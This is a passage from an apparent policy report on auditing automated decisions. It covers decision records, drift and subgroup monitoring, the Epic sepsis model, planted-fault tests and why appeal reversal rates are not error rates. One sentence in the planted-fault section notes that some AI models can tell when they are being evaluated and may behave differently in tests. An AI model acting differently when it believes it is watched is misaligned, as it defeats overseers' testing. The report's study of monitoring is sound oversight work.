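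These totals are weak evidence about real records, since the same person designed the defects and the checks. The individual examples are better evidence. The schema accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were blank. More seriously, a false record passed all four checks. In the true version, three annotators split two to one over whether to label an item a medical device. Brandes changed the dissenting vote to agreement and called the decision unanimous. Someone could detect the change only by comparing the record with the labelling platform's own log. Similarly, an agency could enter "reviewed by caseworker" on every suspended claim, even if no caseworker had reviewed it, and pass any check that uses only the record.

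A wrong decision is easier to find if the record is accurate. In another example, the rule is to flag a change to a trial only if it was made after patients began to enrol. The system never compared the two dates, so it flagged a change made before enrolment began. This record also passed every check, but a reader can find the error by applying the stated rule to the listed dates, and can send an objection to the address in the record.

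### Statements of reasons in practice

Decision records in a set format already exist in large numbers. The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, requires hosting companies that remove a post or restrict an account to send the user a statement of reasons. Platforms also submit a version without personal data to a public database, which listed more than 4.7 billion statements in November 2026.

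Brandes checked the database's 35-field schema against the ten questions. The fields fully cover four: the material, who decided, the rule, and the resulting status. They partly cover two: what was asserted and what the status does not establish. No field records why the matter was unsettled, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone can re-derive it, or how to challenge it. The law requires the statement sent to the user to explain how to challenge the restriction, so the absence of that information from the public copy is less of a concern.

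A record can have a field for the reasons and still not explain the decision. Brandes drew 25 real statements, each from a different platform, had a language model grade them under written rules, and then checked the grades. The schema has a field for why the content falls under the rule, yet 18 statements had no free text explaining what about the item broke the rule, or 24 under a stricter reading. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. Another explained that it did not know the date of the content and had entered the date of the decision so that the upload would work. The best of the 25 named two permissions that a browser extension had requested but did not use.

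The result went against Brandes's prediction that most statements would do well on the rule. But 23 of the statements came from a single day, no second person coded the statements independently, and users may have received fuller ones. The sample is far too small to give a rate for the database, but it does show that a compulsory field can produce an entry with no content.

### When the record exists and the person cannot get it

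A complete and truthful record does not help someone who cannot obtain it. On 25 April 2019 in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Neither victim was using the car, so both were affected persons in the same sense as Ruth's son.

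*Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, describes a Tesla that made a very good record of its crash. Straight afterwards, the car uploaded a "collision snapshot", with what its cameras had detected, to Tesla's servers. The servers confirmed receipt, and the car marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. About two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre for help and was told the data were corrupted. The injured man and the dead woman's family then spent years trying to get the snapshot from Tesla, which told them it did not have it.

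In 2024 their lawyers recovered the parts from the Florida Highway Patrol, which still had them in storage. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held, but a hacker advising the lawyers objected that this could destroy the evidence. He worked from a forensic copy instead and within minutes found the key data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. An engineer on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably deleted the company's central copy. Tesla later told the court that the data had been on its servers all along.

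Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" but denied that it had hidden anything. The lawyer said the data helped Tesla's case because it showed that an attentive driver had time to react. The families' lawyers thought the concealment was deliberate. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence of intent, but she ordered Tesla to repay what the families had spent on retrieving the data. The jury found Tesla 33 per cent liable, and the verdict against it was $243 million.

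Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) is among the groups that have filed briefs supporting Tesla. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the $200 million in punitive damages, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports.

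The families waited more than five years for a record that Tesla had received within moments of the crash. They got it because the police had kept the metal box that stored it and because they found a hacker who could read the data. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not extract it after a similar crash today. Ruth is worse placed than the families were, because everything about her score is on computers that belong to the agency and its suppliers.

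### What record-keeping costs

Keeping records also changes how people work, and some of the changes damage the records. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 of them for the better. Some said colleagues had become more careful with customers' details. But 23 said employees had resisted record-keeping or tried to evade it. One reported that staff had altered information in bulk before an audit to meet their performance targets and changed it back afterwards.

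A chained log would expose that trick because it would keep both changes. It would not help if a caseworker entered something false in the first place. The survey can't show how common either problem is, because the respondents came from an online panel, most had no more than five years' experience, and each described only what they had noticed at work. Still, one credible account of staff rewriting records for an audit is reason enough not to tell an organisation in advance which records an assessor will want.

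The most common reason for keeping records, given by 74 per cent, was to monitor or improve the system's performance. A typical log may therefore be more useful for answering managers' questions than for answering Ruth's.

Managers can also use these records to monitor their staff. A log that shows the tribunal that a caseworker had Ruth's file open for forty seconds also lets a supervisor rank caseworkers by speed. Chappidi and colleagues describe what can follow when employers count card swipes to enforce office attendance. Some employees swipe in and leave again, so the employer sets a minimum stay and has to start recording when people go out. Similarly, a caseworker with a target for careful reading could leave the file open without reading it, which would make the log worse evidence than if nobody had set the target.

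Records also raise privacy concerns for the people in them. To show Ruth why her score was high, the agency has to tell her about a job that turns out to be another woman's. It could tell her that the feed lists a job since January and ask whether she has one, without naming the employer. Cobbe and colleagues warn that detailed records about vulnerable people can do harm if they leak and may attract the police or surveillance agencies. They recommend encryption, strict access controls and a log of who has viewed which records. The agency could, for example, let only people investigating a challenge see the caseworkers' timings.

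Recording everything is expensive, increases the harm a leak can do, and can give a reviewer more material than they can get through. The agency can choose better what to record by listing the questions people need answered, because it can then drop any field that no question requires. The law sets minimum periods for keeping some logs, but for Ruth to challenge her decision, the agency has to keep her log and the model version used in her case at least until she can no longer appeal.

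### The reconstruction test

An outsider can test all this by reconstructing randomly chosen past decisions from the records alone. Brandes did not study whether readers of a good record can explain, bound, re-derive and challenge the decision, but this test measures that on real cases.

The assessor should sample cases from a list that the log's keeper did not write, such as the bank's list of missed payments, because sampling from the log would miss any decision that was never entered in it. The sample should include people who never complained and decisions made before the last model change. Its size depends on how precise the result has to be. The agency should hand over the records the same day, so that nobody has time to alter them.

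The outsider needs to understand benefits but must have had no part in the decisions. A welfare adviser or a caseworker from another agency would do. She may not ask anyone what an entry means. For each case, she answers the ten questions in her own words, cites the entry she relied on, and reruns the score if the records indicate that this is possible. Where she has to guess, she writes down what was missing.

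In Ruth's case as the agency left it, she would find the date, the score of 86 and the stop in the log. She could not reproduce the score, because the provider has kept only its latest model, and she would find no reason for the 80. If the log included the fields that matched Ruth to the job, she would probably spot the likely error within minutes. Finding it would count in favour of the records, even though it would reflect badly on the decision.

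A second person then compares her account with evidence from outside the agency, because a well-written false record would have fooled her. Ruth has her letter and bank statements, and can say whether anyone asked her about a job. The provider has its own log of the scores it returned. The assessor should report untrue records separately from incomplete ones, because an agency can fix a missing field with a software change, while a false entry calls for asking who wrote it and why.

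For some of the sampled decisions, the assessor should also ask the people affected to request their own records through whatever route the agency offers the public. The assessor notes how many days each reply takes and whether the person receives the same records the outsider had.

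## Does monitoring notice harm to the people affected?

An outsider with good records can work out why Ruth's payment stopped, but only once somebody has identified her case. If the employment feed has matched two hundred other claimants to strangers' jobs, few of them will reach a tribunal. The agency will find the others only if it measures the right things while the system is running.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes what organisations measure now and where they have difficulty. NIST, the US standards agency, published the report in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The researchers held three workshops in April and May 2025 with people from federal agencies, companies, universities and civil society, and reviewed 87 papers. They concentrated on generative AI, and they recorded what practitioners told them without counting how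 many organisations had each problem.

They sort monitoring into six categories. The last column of the table applies each one to Ruth's case.

| Category | What staff measure | Would it register what happened to Ruth? |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Only if someone compares scores with the facts. The model did what its makers intended, using another woman's job. |
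| Operational | Whether the service stays up and runs consistently | No. Her score arrived on time. |
| Human factors | How people interact with the system | Probably not. The caseworker uses the system and Ruth does not. |
| Security | Weakness to attack and misuse | No. Nobody attacked anything. |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Only if a rule covers data matching and someone checks it. |
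| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | In principle, if the agency counts wrongful suspensions. |

Human factors, which seems the natural category for people's experiences, came up proportionally more often among workshop participants than in the papers, but most of the participants' questions were about users. An agency could learn from this kind of monitoring that caseworkers find the screen unhelpful without learning anything about the claimants.

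Ruth's case fits best under large-scale impacts, where participants were still asking how to define an impact. One paper in the review discusses how incident reports could capture harm that is spread over thousands of people and may be invisible in any single case.

Rao and colleagues also found gaps that affect all six categories. Practitioners have no agreed standards for monitoring methods. Each organisation sees only part of the system. In Ruth's case, the provider doesn't know whose rent went unpaid, and the agency doesn't know how the model works. Incident databases use different criteria, and participants thought the databases depended too much on news coverage. Participants also said the plan for dealing with what monitoring finds was often unclear. One asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

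### What a drift alarm can pick up

A lot of automated monitoring looks for drift, a change over time in the data going into a model or the results coming out. One common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which appears in the review of 44 studies by Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*. It compares the share of cases in each score band at launch (*e*) with the share now (*a*), and adds up the results for all the bands:

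PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* / *e*)

If nothing has moved, every term is zero. Suppose the agency's scores have changed like this:

| Score | Share at launch | Share this month | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40 | 70% | 60% | 0.015 |
| 41 to 80 | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| 81 to 100 | 5% | 10% | 0.035 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.059 |

Under a rule of thumb from credit scoring, a value below 0.1 counts as stable and one above 0.25 as a large shift. By that rule the agency has no reason to investigate, even though twice the usual share of claimants lost their payments that month.

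The index also measures only change. If the feed was already mixing up people with the same name when the system went live, those mistakes are part of the baseline, and the index can stay at zero while they continue. It can also rise for harmless reasons, such as seasonal workers claiming every November. Nirujan and colleagues report that badly calibrated monitors produce so many of these alarms that some teams ignore them or switch the monitors off.

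Two of the reviewed studies try to make the alarms more useful. One traces a shift back to its likely source, so that staff can tell a data-processing fault from a seasonal change. The other adds artificial drift during development to test which measure best tracks the loss of accuracy, and concludes that this depends on the application. A daily count of suspensions would be simpler for the agency and would have shown the doubling at once.

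### Why averages miss small groups

Suppose the agency decides 10,000 claims a month and knows which decisions were wrong. The error rate is 5 per cent for everyone until a change to the feed doubles it for a group that makes up 2 per cent of claimants.

| | Claims | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 200 | 10 (5%) | 20 (10%) |
| Everyone else | 9,800 | 490 (5%) | 490 (5%) |
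| Total | 10,000 | 500 (5.0%) | 510 (5.1%) |

The monthly total typically varies by about 22 errors in either direction by chance (one standard deviation), so nobody would notice ten more. The group's own monthly count typically varies by only about three, so a jump of ten would stand out.

The agency has to know which group to look at. Breakdowns by sex, age and ethnicity might miss Ruth's group, which is everyone the feed matched on name and birth date alone. That group may overlap with an ethnic group, since in some communities many people share a few surnames, but a breakdown by type of match would find it faster. Changes in very small groups are harder to detect. In a group of 20 people, the expected number of errors rises only from one to two, so a single month's figures can't show whether the error rate has changed. The agency would have to combine several months of figures, and people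 would keep losing money in the meantime.

Few developers seem to keep the figures needed to notice harm to the people affected. Nirujan and colleagues cover a study of 85 open-source projects that already used software tools for fairness, privacy or explanation. The developers mostly logged training metrics and system performance, and rarely logged results for subgroups.

### Mistakes that leave no outcome

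Finding out which decisions were wrong is often the hardest part. When a bank lends to someone who defaults, the loss appears in its accounts, but if it refuses someone who would have repaid, it has no record of the mistake because she never had a loan to repay. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decisions themselves determine which outcomes anyone can observe. A bank that judges its model by its accounts will therefore learn almost nothing about the people it should have accepted.

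Ruth's suspension left a trace because she rang the agency. Another claimant might get the same letter, assume the agency must be right, and move in with her sister. After a few months without hearing from her, the agency closes her claim. If whoever evaluates the score counts closed claims as fraud prevented, they will record her case as a success.

Hospitals have a related problem, because a correct warning can look like a mistake if treatment prevents the harm. Suppose a model raises alerts for 100 patients, 50 of whom would get worse without treatment. Doctors act on the alerts and prevent this in 30 cases. Only 20 patients get worse, so the alerts appear to have been right 20 per cent of the time instead of 50. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 0.16,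 the apparent share of correct alerts was about 65 per cent too low, although the model had not changed.

Their correction adds back the cases that treatment prevented. In the example, alerts prevented the outcome in 3 per cent of all patients and the model flagged 10 per cent, so the true share is 0.20 + 0.03/0.10 = 0.50. To use the correction, a hospital has to know how well the treatment works. That requires an assumption nobody can test, that the hospital has accounted for everything that influenced both who received treatment and how they fared. The hospital could instead withhold alerts for a few randomly chosen patients and see what happens to them, but Ansari and colleagues point out that this is ethically problematic once doctors rely on the alerts.

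That objection is much weaker for refusals, because the people in the random sample get an extra review and lose nothing. The agency could draw 200 suspended claims at random each month and have a caseworker decide them afresh without seeing the score. The caseworker would need to contact the claimant and, where necessary, the employer, because checking the same feed again would repeat its mistakes. If 30 of the 200 suspensions are wrong, the error rate among all suspensions is probably between 10 and 20 per cent, or 100 to 200 people a month at an agency that suspends 1,000 claims. The agency should add cases from small groups, because a group that makes up 2 per cent of suspensions would supply only about four of the 200.

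Random review works less well when the dispute is about a prediction. A reviewer can discover that the bank recorded an applicant's income wrongly, but not whether she would have repaid. To learn whether applicants like her repay, the bank would have to lend to a random few of the people it narrowly refused, and accept some losses.

Outcomes can also arrive too late to be much use. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests tracking an earlier outcome as a warning, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts thirty-day survival. The agency could track the share of suspensions that caseworkers lift within a week, long before any tribunal has ruled. That share would be little use as a warning if caseworkers approved suspensions without reading them, which is another reason for the random reviews.

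### Complaints, and the people who don't make them

Complaints contain something that no drift measure does. "I have never worked there" identifies the fault in Ruth's case in five words. Nirujan and colleagues describe a study in which reports from users helped developers find patterns of failure they had not recognised. The agency can learn from such calls only if someone can see that six people said the same thing in a month. If the person on the phone records each call as "payment query", the pattern is lost. (What Ruth should get in reply to her own complaint is a separate matter.)

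Complaints come from an unrepresentative group. A participant in the NIST workshops expected people to ignore automated requests for feedback, or to answer only if they were unhappy. Rao and colleagues also cite research on people who stay silent because reporting is too much work or because they don't know they can. Ruth knew that her payment had stopped, but a job applicant whom software has filtered out may not know there was anything to complain about. Other people blame themselves, can't read the letter, or depend on the organisation too much to risk annoying it.

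A low number of complaints may mean that there are few errors or that complaining is difficult, and the random reviews can show which. If the reviews suggest 150 wrongful suspensions a month and the agency receives 12 complaints about them, it is hearing from fewer than one in ten of the people harmed. The agency should make the same comparison for each group of claimants. If one in five wronged native speakers complains but only one in fifty other wronged claimants does, an agency that sets its priorities by complaints will mostly fix the problems that affect native speakers.

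### The Epic sepsis model

In one well-documented case, a model used in hospitals spread faster than the checks on it. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of a sepsis-warning model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals from December 2018 to October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18 per cent of the total) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67 per cent). Only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis. The model identified just 183 sepsis patients whom doctors had not treated in time, the group that most needed the alerts.

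The researchers summarised the accuracy of Epic's model with the AUROC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The model's AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

Epic's own figures were better, largely because it defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he thought too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. A hospital that monitored the model against the same codes could have kept getting reassuring results.

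Later research found that the model did no better than a coin toss when given only data from before patients had tests or treatment, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Its inputs included antibiotics, so a score could go up because a doctor already suspected an infection. Results also varied widely between hospitals, ranging from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside checks, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

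Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in live use on 227,091 hospital visits across four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, and it did better at every site. They found no sign that it worked unusually badly for any group by age, sex, race or ethnicity. Epic cited the study as independent validation in a statement to the journalist Vaidya.

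The improvement is real, but hospitals still have to do their own checks. When the alert threshold was set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its threshold from elsewhere could miss many cases. More than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results.

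Selective labels affect even this careful study. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody suspected was not counted as a missed case. They also followed Epic's advice to exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan.

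### What hospitals say they monitor

Most US hospitals that use predictive AI say they check it after deployment. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports survey answers from 1,587 such hospitals in 2024. Of these, 79 per cent said they had evaluated or monitored at least some models after deployment, and 58 per cent said they had done so for all or most. Another 18 per cent did not know, although the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's IT.

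These figures probably make hospitals in general look better than they are, because only 51 per cent of those invited replied, and the weighting for non-response can correct only for known characteristics such as size and region. The figures also don't distinguish between hospitals that calculate accuracy once a year and those that search every week for missed patients. Three-quarters of the hospitals said that several bodies were accountable for evaluating the models, and a quarter named four. This might mean that the models are checked thoroughly, or that each body assumes another is checking them.

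Local checks are less common at hospitals that serve disadvantaged patients. Chang and colleagues found that small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to evaluate accuracy and bias locally. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, which uses the 2023 survey, reports the same for hospitals in the most deprived areas. The evidence on public agencies is weaker still. Rao and colleagues cite one expert's judgement that many US federal agencies lack critical capacity to oversee algorithms.

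### Planting a fault

An assessor can test whether an organisation's monitoring of a system works by planting a fault of known size at a known time and measuring how long the organisation takes to notice it. Asking the organisation whether it monitors the system can't establish this.

She needs a copy of the system that cannot stop anyone's payment. The copy scores recorded or invented claims and sends the results to the usual monitoring screens and staff. Staff should know that tests happen, but not when, and one senior manager should know enough about each test to call it off if it causes confusion. Alternatively, she can replay an old fault by running the data from the month of Ruth's suspension through today's monitors. A replay is cheaper and more realistic, but staff may have since added an alarm for that fault.

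The results might look like this, with invented figures:

| Planted fault | Who noticed | After how long | Claimants affected by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feed matches 2% of claimants on name alone | Nobody | Test ended at 60 days | 240 |
| The threshold slips from 80 to 70 | An analyst, from the daily count of suspensions | 1 day | 35 |
| The provider changes the model without notice | An analyst, from a drift alarm | 16 days | 80 |
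| Letters carry a wrong telephone number | A caseworker, after a test claimant wrote in | 9 days | 300 |

The assessor should record separately when an alarm went off, when a person read it, and when it reached someone able to stop the system. In the third row, the alarm might have gone off on day 2 and sat unread for two weeks, a delay that better software would not fix.

The assessor should also include periods with no fault and record how often staff report one anyway, because a team that raises the alarm every week will catch every real fault, but its alarms will be of little use. Complaints need a separate check, since nobody loses money in a safe copy and so nobody has a reason to complain. Test callers can ring the real telephone line about invented claims and say that the job on the file isn't theirs. The assessor then finds out whether that message reaches the people who run the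 feed.

An outsider should choose the faults, using old complaints and the map of the decision, and the agency should commit in advance to how quickly it ought to notice each one. The test can still cover only faults that somebody thought of. Some AI models can also tell when they are being evaluated, as Rao and colleagues note, so an agent may behave differently in the copy than in live use.

### Privacy and cost

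To check errors by ethnicity, disability or language, the agency must hold that information about claimants, and those who already distrust the agency have good reason to object. Rao and colleagues report the worry that timestamps and activity details can identify people even without their names. A common safeguard is to leave small groups out of the figures, but their problems are the ones an average is most likely to miss.

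The agency can reduce the risk without giving up the checks. A separate team could hold the sensitive data and pass on only error rates, and the agency could send figures for small groups to the regulator without publishing them. Some of the most useful breakdowns need no new personal data. For example, the agency already knows which claimants the feed matched on name and birth date alone.

The other common objection is cost. Workshop participants said that comprehensive monitoring was expensive, qualified staff were hard to find, and field studies could take months to get approved. But the agency only needs to review a random sample. At 45 minutes each, 200 reviews a month take 150 hours, or roughly one full-time caseworker. That is a modest expense for an agency that may be wrongly stopping 150 people's payments in the same month.

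A small hospital may have no one to spare for monitoring, but it can share the work with other facilities. Nirujan and colleagues describe Assess-AI, a registry run by the American College of Radiology. Many facilities send it scan data and radiologists' reports with patients' identities removed. Software compares each model's findings with the reports, and clinical administrators can look into the disagreements.

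## Can an affected person get a reply and a real review?

Ruth can't wait for the agency's monitoring to find the fault in its data feed, because her rent is due. She has to challenge the suspension herself, which takes six steps: learn of the suspension, get reasons, file a challenge, have it reviewed by someone with authority and evidence, receive a decision, and get a remedy. People drop out at every step. If four in five get through each one, only about a quarter (0.8⁶ = 0.26) complete all six, even though no single step looks especially bad.

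Principle 31 of the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) sets eight criteria for complaint procedures outside the courts, whether a state or a company runs them. The procedures should be legitimate, accessible, predictable, equitable, transparent, compatible with human rights, and a source of continuous learning. Those that a company runs itself should also be based on dialogue with the people they are for. The UN human rights office, OHCHR (2021), describes the criteria as a benchmark for designing, assessing and revising such procedures. The table applies the criteria to Ruth's path, using invented examples of failures.

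| Step | Criterion | How it fails | What would show the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Accessible: people know the procedure exists | The letter gives a telephone number but mentions no right to challenge | Ask people who got the letter last month what they could do about it |
| Reasons | Equitable: people have the information and advice they need to take part | The letter says only that the claim "requires checks" | Ask a welfare adviser to read it and name the fact in dispute |
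| Filing | Accessible: people who face barriers get help | The form requires an online account, which the agency locked when it suspended the claim | Try to file by telephone, on paper and in another language |
| Review | Legitimate: users can trust it, and someone is accountable for its fairness | The reviewer sees the 86 but not the job record, and can't lift the suspension | Compare the reviewer's screen and permissions with what the case needs |
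| Decision | Predictable: each stage has a known time frame | The case stays "under review" | Look up the age of the oldest open case |
| Remedy | Compatible with human rights | Payments restart, but Ruth never gets the missed months | Check her bank account |

The age of the oldest open case matters because agencies usually report the average time for cases they have closed. An agency that closes easy cases in a week and never works on the hard ones will report a short average time.

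According to the UN's commentary on dialogue, a company cannot legitimately be the subject of a complaint and also decide the outcome alone, so if the two sides can't agree, an independent third party should decide. By that standard, the agency's claims review team is a sensible place for Ruth to start, but she still needs the tribunal.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) offers a shorter practical test, which is whether someone affected by a decision can see how to challenge it, have it reconsidered promptly and impartially, and get an explanation and a remedy that fit the publicly declared rules. Ruth's agency fails the last part even if a sympathetic reviewer restores her payment, because the agency has never published a reason for the 80 that an explanation could refer to.

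Abiri adds details that an assessor can check. Deadlines should be short and public, and silence should not count as a refusal. The reviewer should answer each substantial point. The organisation should not be able to withdraw the reviewer's access to the record, including material about the model where the reasoning depends on it. A company's internal appeals unit can do the first review if it is separate from the people who made the decision and if the case can then go to an outside body.

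Abiri, however, is mainly concerned with legitimacy in the sense of people believing that an organisation uses its power rightfully, and that belief is weak evidence that a review works. Abiri cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang in which legal form alone, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made policies, including online censorship, seem more legitimate to people in China. Similarly, a claimant who receives a courteous, well-organised refusal may be satisfied with a review team that never overturns anything, so a satisfaction survey can't replace checking what reviewers do.

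### Evidence that should overturn a decision

Even a caseworker who wants to help Ruth needs grounds for setting the score aside. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should make an organisation change a decision by its own standards. They start by comparing the decision that a person's true circumstances warrant with the one the organisation actually makes:

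Warranted: suspend if *p*(*x*) > τ

Actual: suspend if *p̂*(*x̃*) > τ

Here *x* is the truth about the person and *x̃* is what the organisation has on file. The true probability of error or fraud for someone with those characteristics is *p*, and the model's estimate is *p̂*. The threshold is τ. For Ruth, τ is 0.80, the estimate is 0.86, and the file includes another woman's job. The decision can therefore be wrong because of the model, the file, or both.

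The explanations that software usually generates help little here. One common type, the counterfactual explanation, describes a small change that would have produced the opposite result. Suppose Ruth learns from one that she would have scored 79 if her rent were £20 lower. She may reasonably think that two people who differ by £20 in rent should get the same decision. If she is right, the model has made a mistake about one of them, but the explanation doesn't show which. Perhaps the agency should have suspended the other person as well. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for two other popular methods, even assuming the person's intuition is correct.

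They identify three kinds of evidence that do bear on the person's own case. The one relevant to Ruth is a wrong feature value, meaning a false entry in her file. One of their examples is a public record that belongs to a different person with the same name. Ruth needs to see the data the agency used and have the agency rerun the model with the correction. If her score falls from 86 to 35, the agency has to lift the suspension or admit that it doesn't trust its own model. If it falls only to 82, the agency has made a mistake about her job, but the suspension stands under its own rule.

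Predictive multiplicity is disagreement between models that are equally good. Developers make some arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers it starts from, and different choices can give models with the same overall accuracy that disagree about particular people. Suppose the provider trains 50 such models, and 32 put a claimant above the threshold while 18 put him below. Whichever answer is right, at least 18 of the models are wrong about him. So the chance that a model drawn from this set gets his case wrong is at least

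min(32/50, 18/50) = 0.36

That is a strong reason for a person to look again, though it doesn't prove that he should win. Agreement between the models proves even less, because the calculation assumes that the file is accurate. All 50 models might flag Ruth because they would all read the same false job in her file.

Overruling evidence is a fact that the model did not use. If software flags a student for cheating, the student might produce early drafts and the document's version history. If the job on Ruth's file had been hers, she might have had a letter showing that she resigned before her first day. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal decision-maker with more evidence makes, on average, no more mistakes than one with less. But the agency has no model that calculates how much such a letter should lower the score, so Ruth would have to persuade somebody to lower it.

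The framework takes the organisation's aims and threshold as given. As the paper acknowledges, it doesn't cover Ruth's objection that a score is not a good enough reason to stop anyone's rent money, so she would have to take that to the tribunal. The framework also works best when both sides want the right answer, which is harder to assume of an insurer that saves money whenever a patient accepts a wrongful refusal.

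### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Organisations often publish the share of appeals that succeed. This figure doesn't measure the share of all decisions that were wrong, though readers often assume it does. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions, 200 people appeal, and 120 win, a reversal rate of 60 per cent. The number of wrong decisions among the other 9,800 could be zero if everyone with a good case appealed, 5,880 if those decisions were wrong as often as the appealed ones, or anything in between.

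Only a random review of the decisions nobody appealed can narrow down the overall error rate. If reviewers re-examine 200 of the 9,800 unappealed decisions and find 10 wrong, the best estimate is that 490 of the 9,800 are wrong, with a plausible range of roughly 270 to 880. Adding the 120 successful appeals gives an overall error rate of about 6 per cent, a tenth of the reversal rate on appeal.

The same problem occurs on a very large scale in US health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that the government pays to cover mainly older people, and they require advance approval for many treatments. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health research organisation KFF, gives the figures for 2024. The approximate counts of appeals are calculated from its percentages.

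| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 52.8 million | |
| Denied in full or in part | 4.1 million | 7.7% of requests |
| Appealed | about 470,000 | 11.5% of denials |
| Overturned in full or in part | about 380,000 | 80.7% of appeals |
| Never appealed | about 3.6 million | 88.5% of denials |

Even if every appeal reached the right result, the share of denials that were at least partly wrong could be anywhere from 9 to 98 per cent. The data don't record which denials involved AI, so they aren't a direct measure of any software's accuracy.

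A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the insurer misjudged the information it had. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. Insurers also differ widely. Patients and doctors appealed 1.6 per cent of denials at Kaiser and 19.9 per cent at CVS. Centene overturned 95.5 per cent of the denials that people appealed, perhaps because it makes worse initial decisions than its rivals, asks for more paperwork or has more generous reviewers.

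KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67 per cent of appealed denials in 2025. This figure covers fewer insurers than the earlier 80.7 per cent and only non-urgent requests, so the drop does not show a trend. Insurers also only have to publish percentages, so one that reports overturning 0 per cent may have rejected a thousand appeals or received none.

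A high reversal rate can even be a sign of careful review. In Medicare Advantage, an independent body automatically reviews any denial that the insurer upholds. Two other kinds of plan in KFF's data have no automatic outside review, and their reversal rates were 47 and 43 per cent. According to KFF, the US health department's inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers examine their own denials more carefully.

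The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to send statements of reasons. It also lets users complain to the platform for free and take disputes to certified outside bodies, whose decisions are not binding. By the European Commission's count, users challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own procedures in roughly the first two years, and platforms reversed about 30 per cent of them. In the first half of 2025, the outside bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed.

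One of those bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, reported in September 2025 that more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions favoured the user. That total included default decisions, in which the user won because the platform had not supplied the disputed content. So the reversal rate may be 30, 52 or over 75 per cent, depending on who appeals, who reviews and whether the platform supplies the content. None of these figures measures the share of posts that platforms wrongly remove.

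### The "90% error rate" of nH Predict

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, shows how people can treat a reversal rate as an error rate in public debate. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, which predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing them with a database of six million others. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* reports that insurers deny requests for this kind of care at a substantially higher rate than requests overall.

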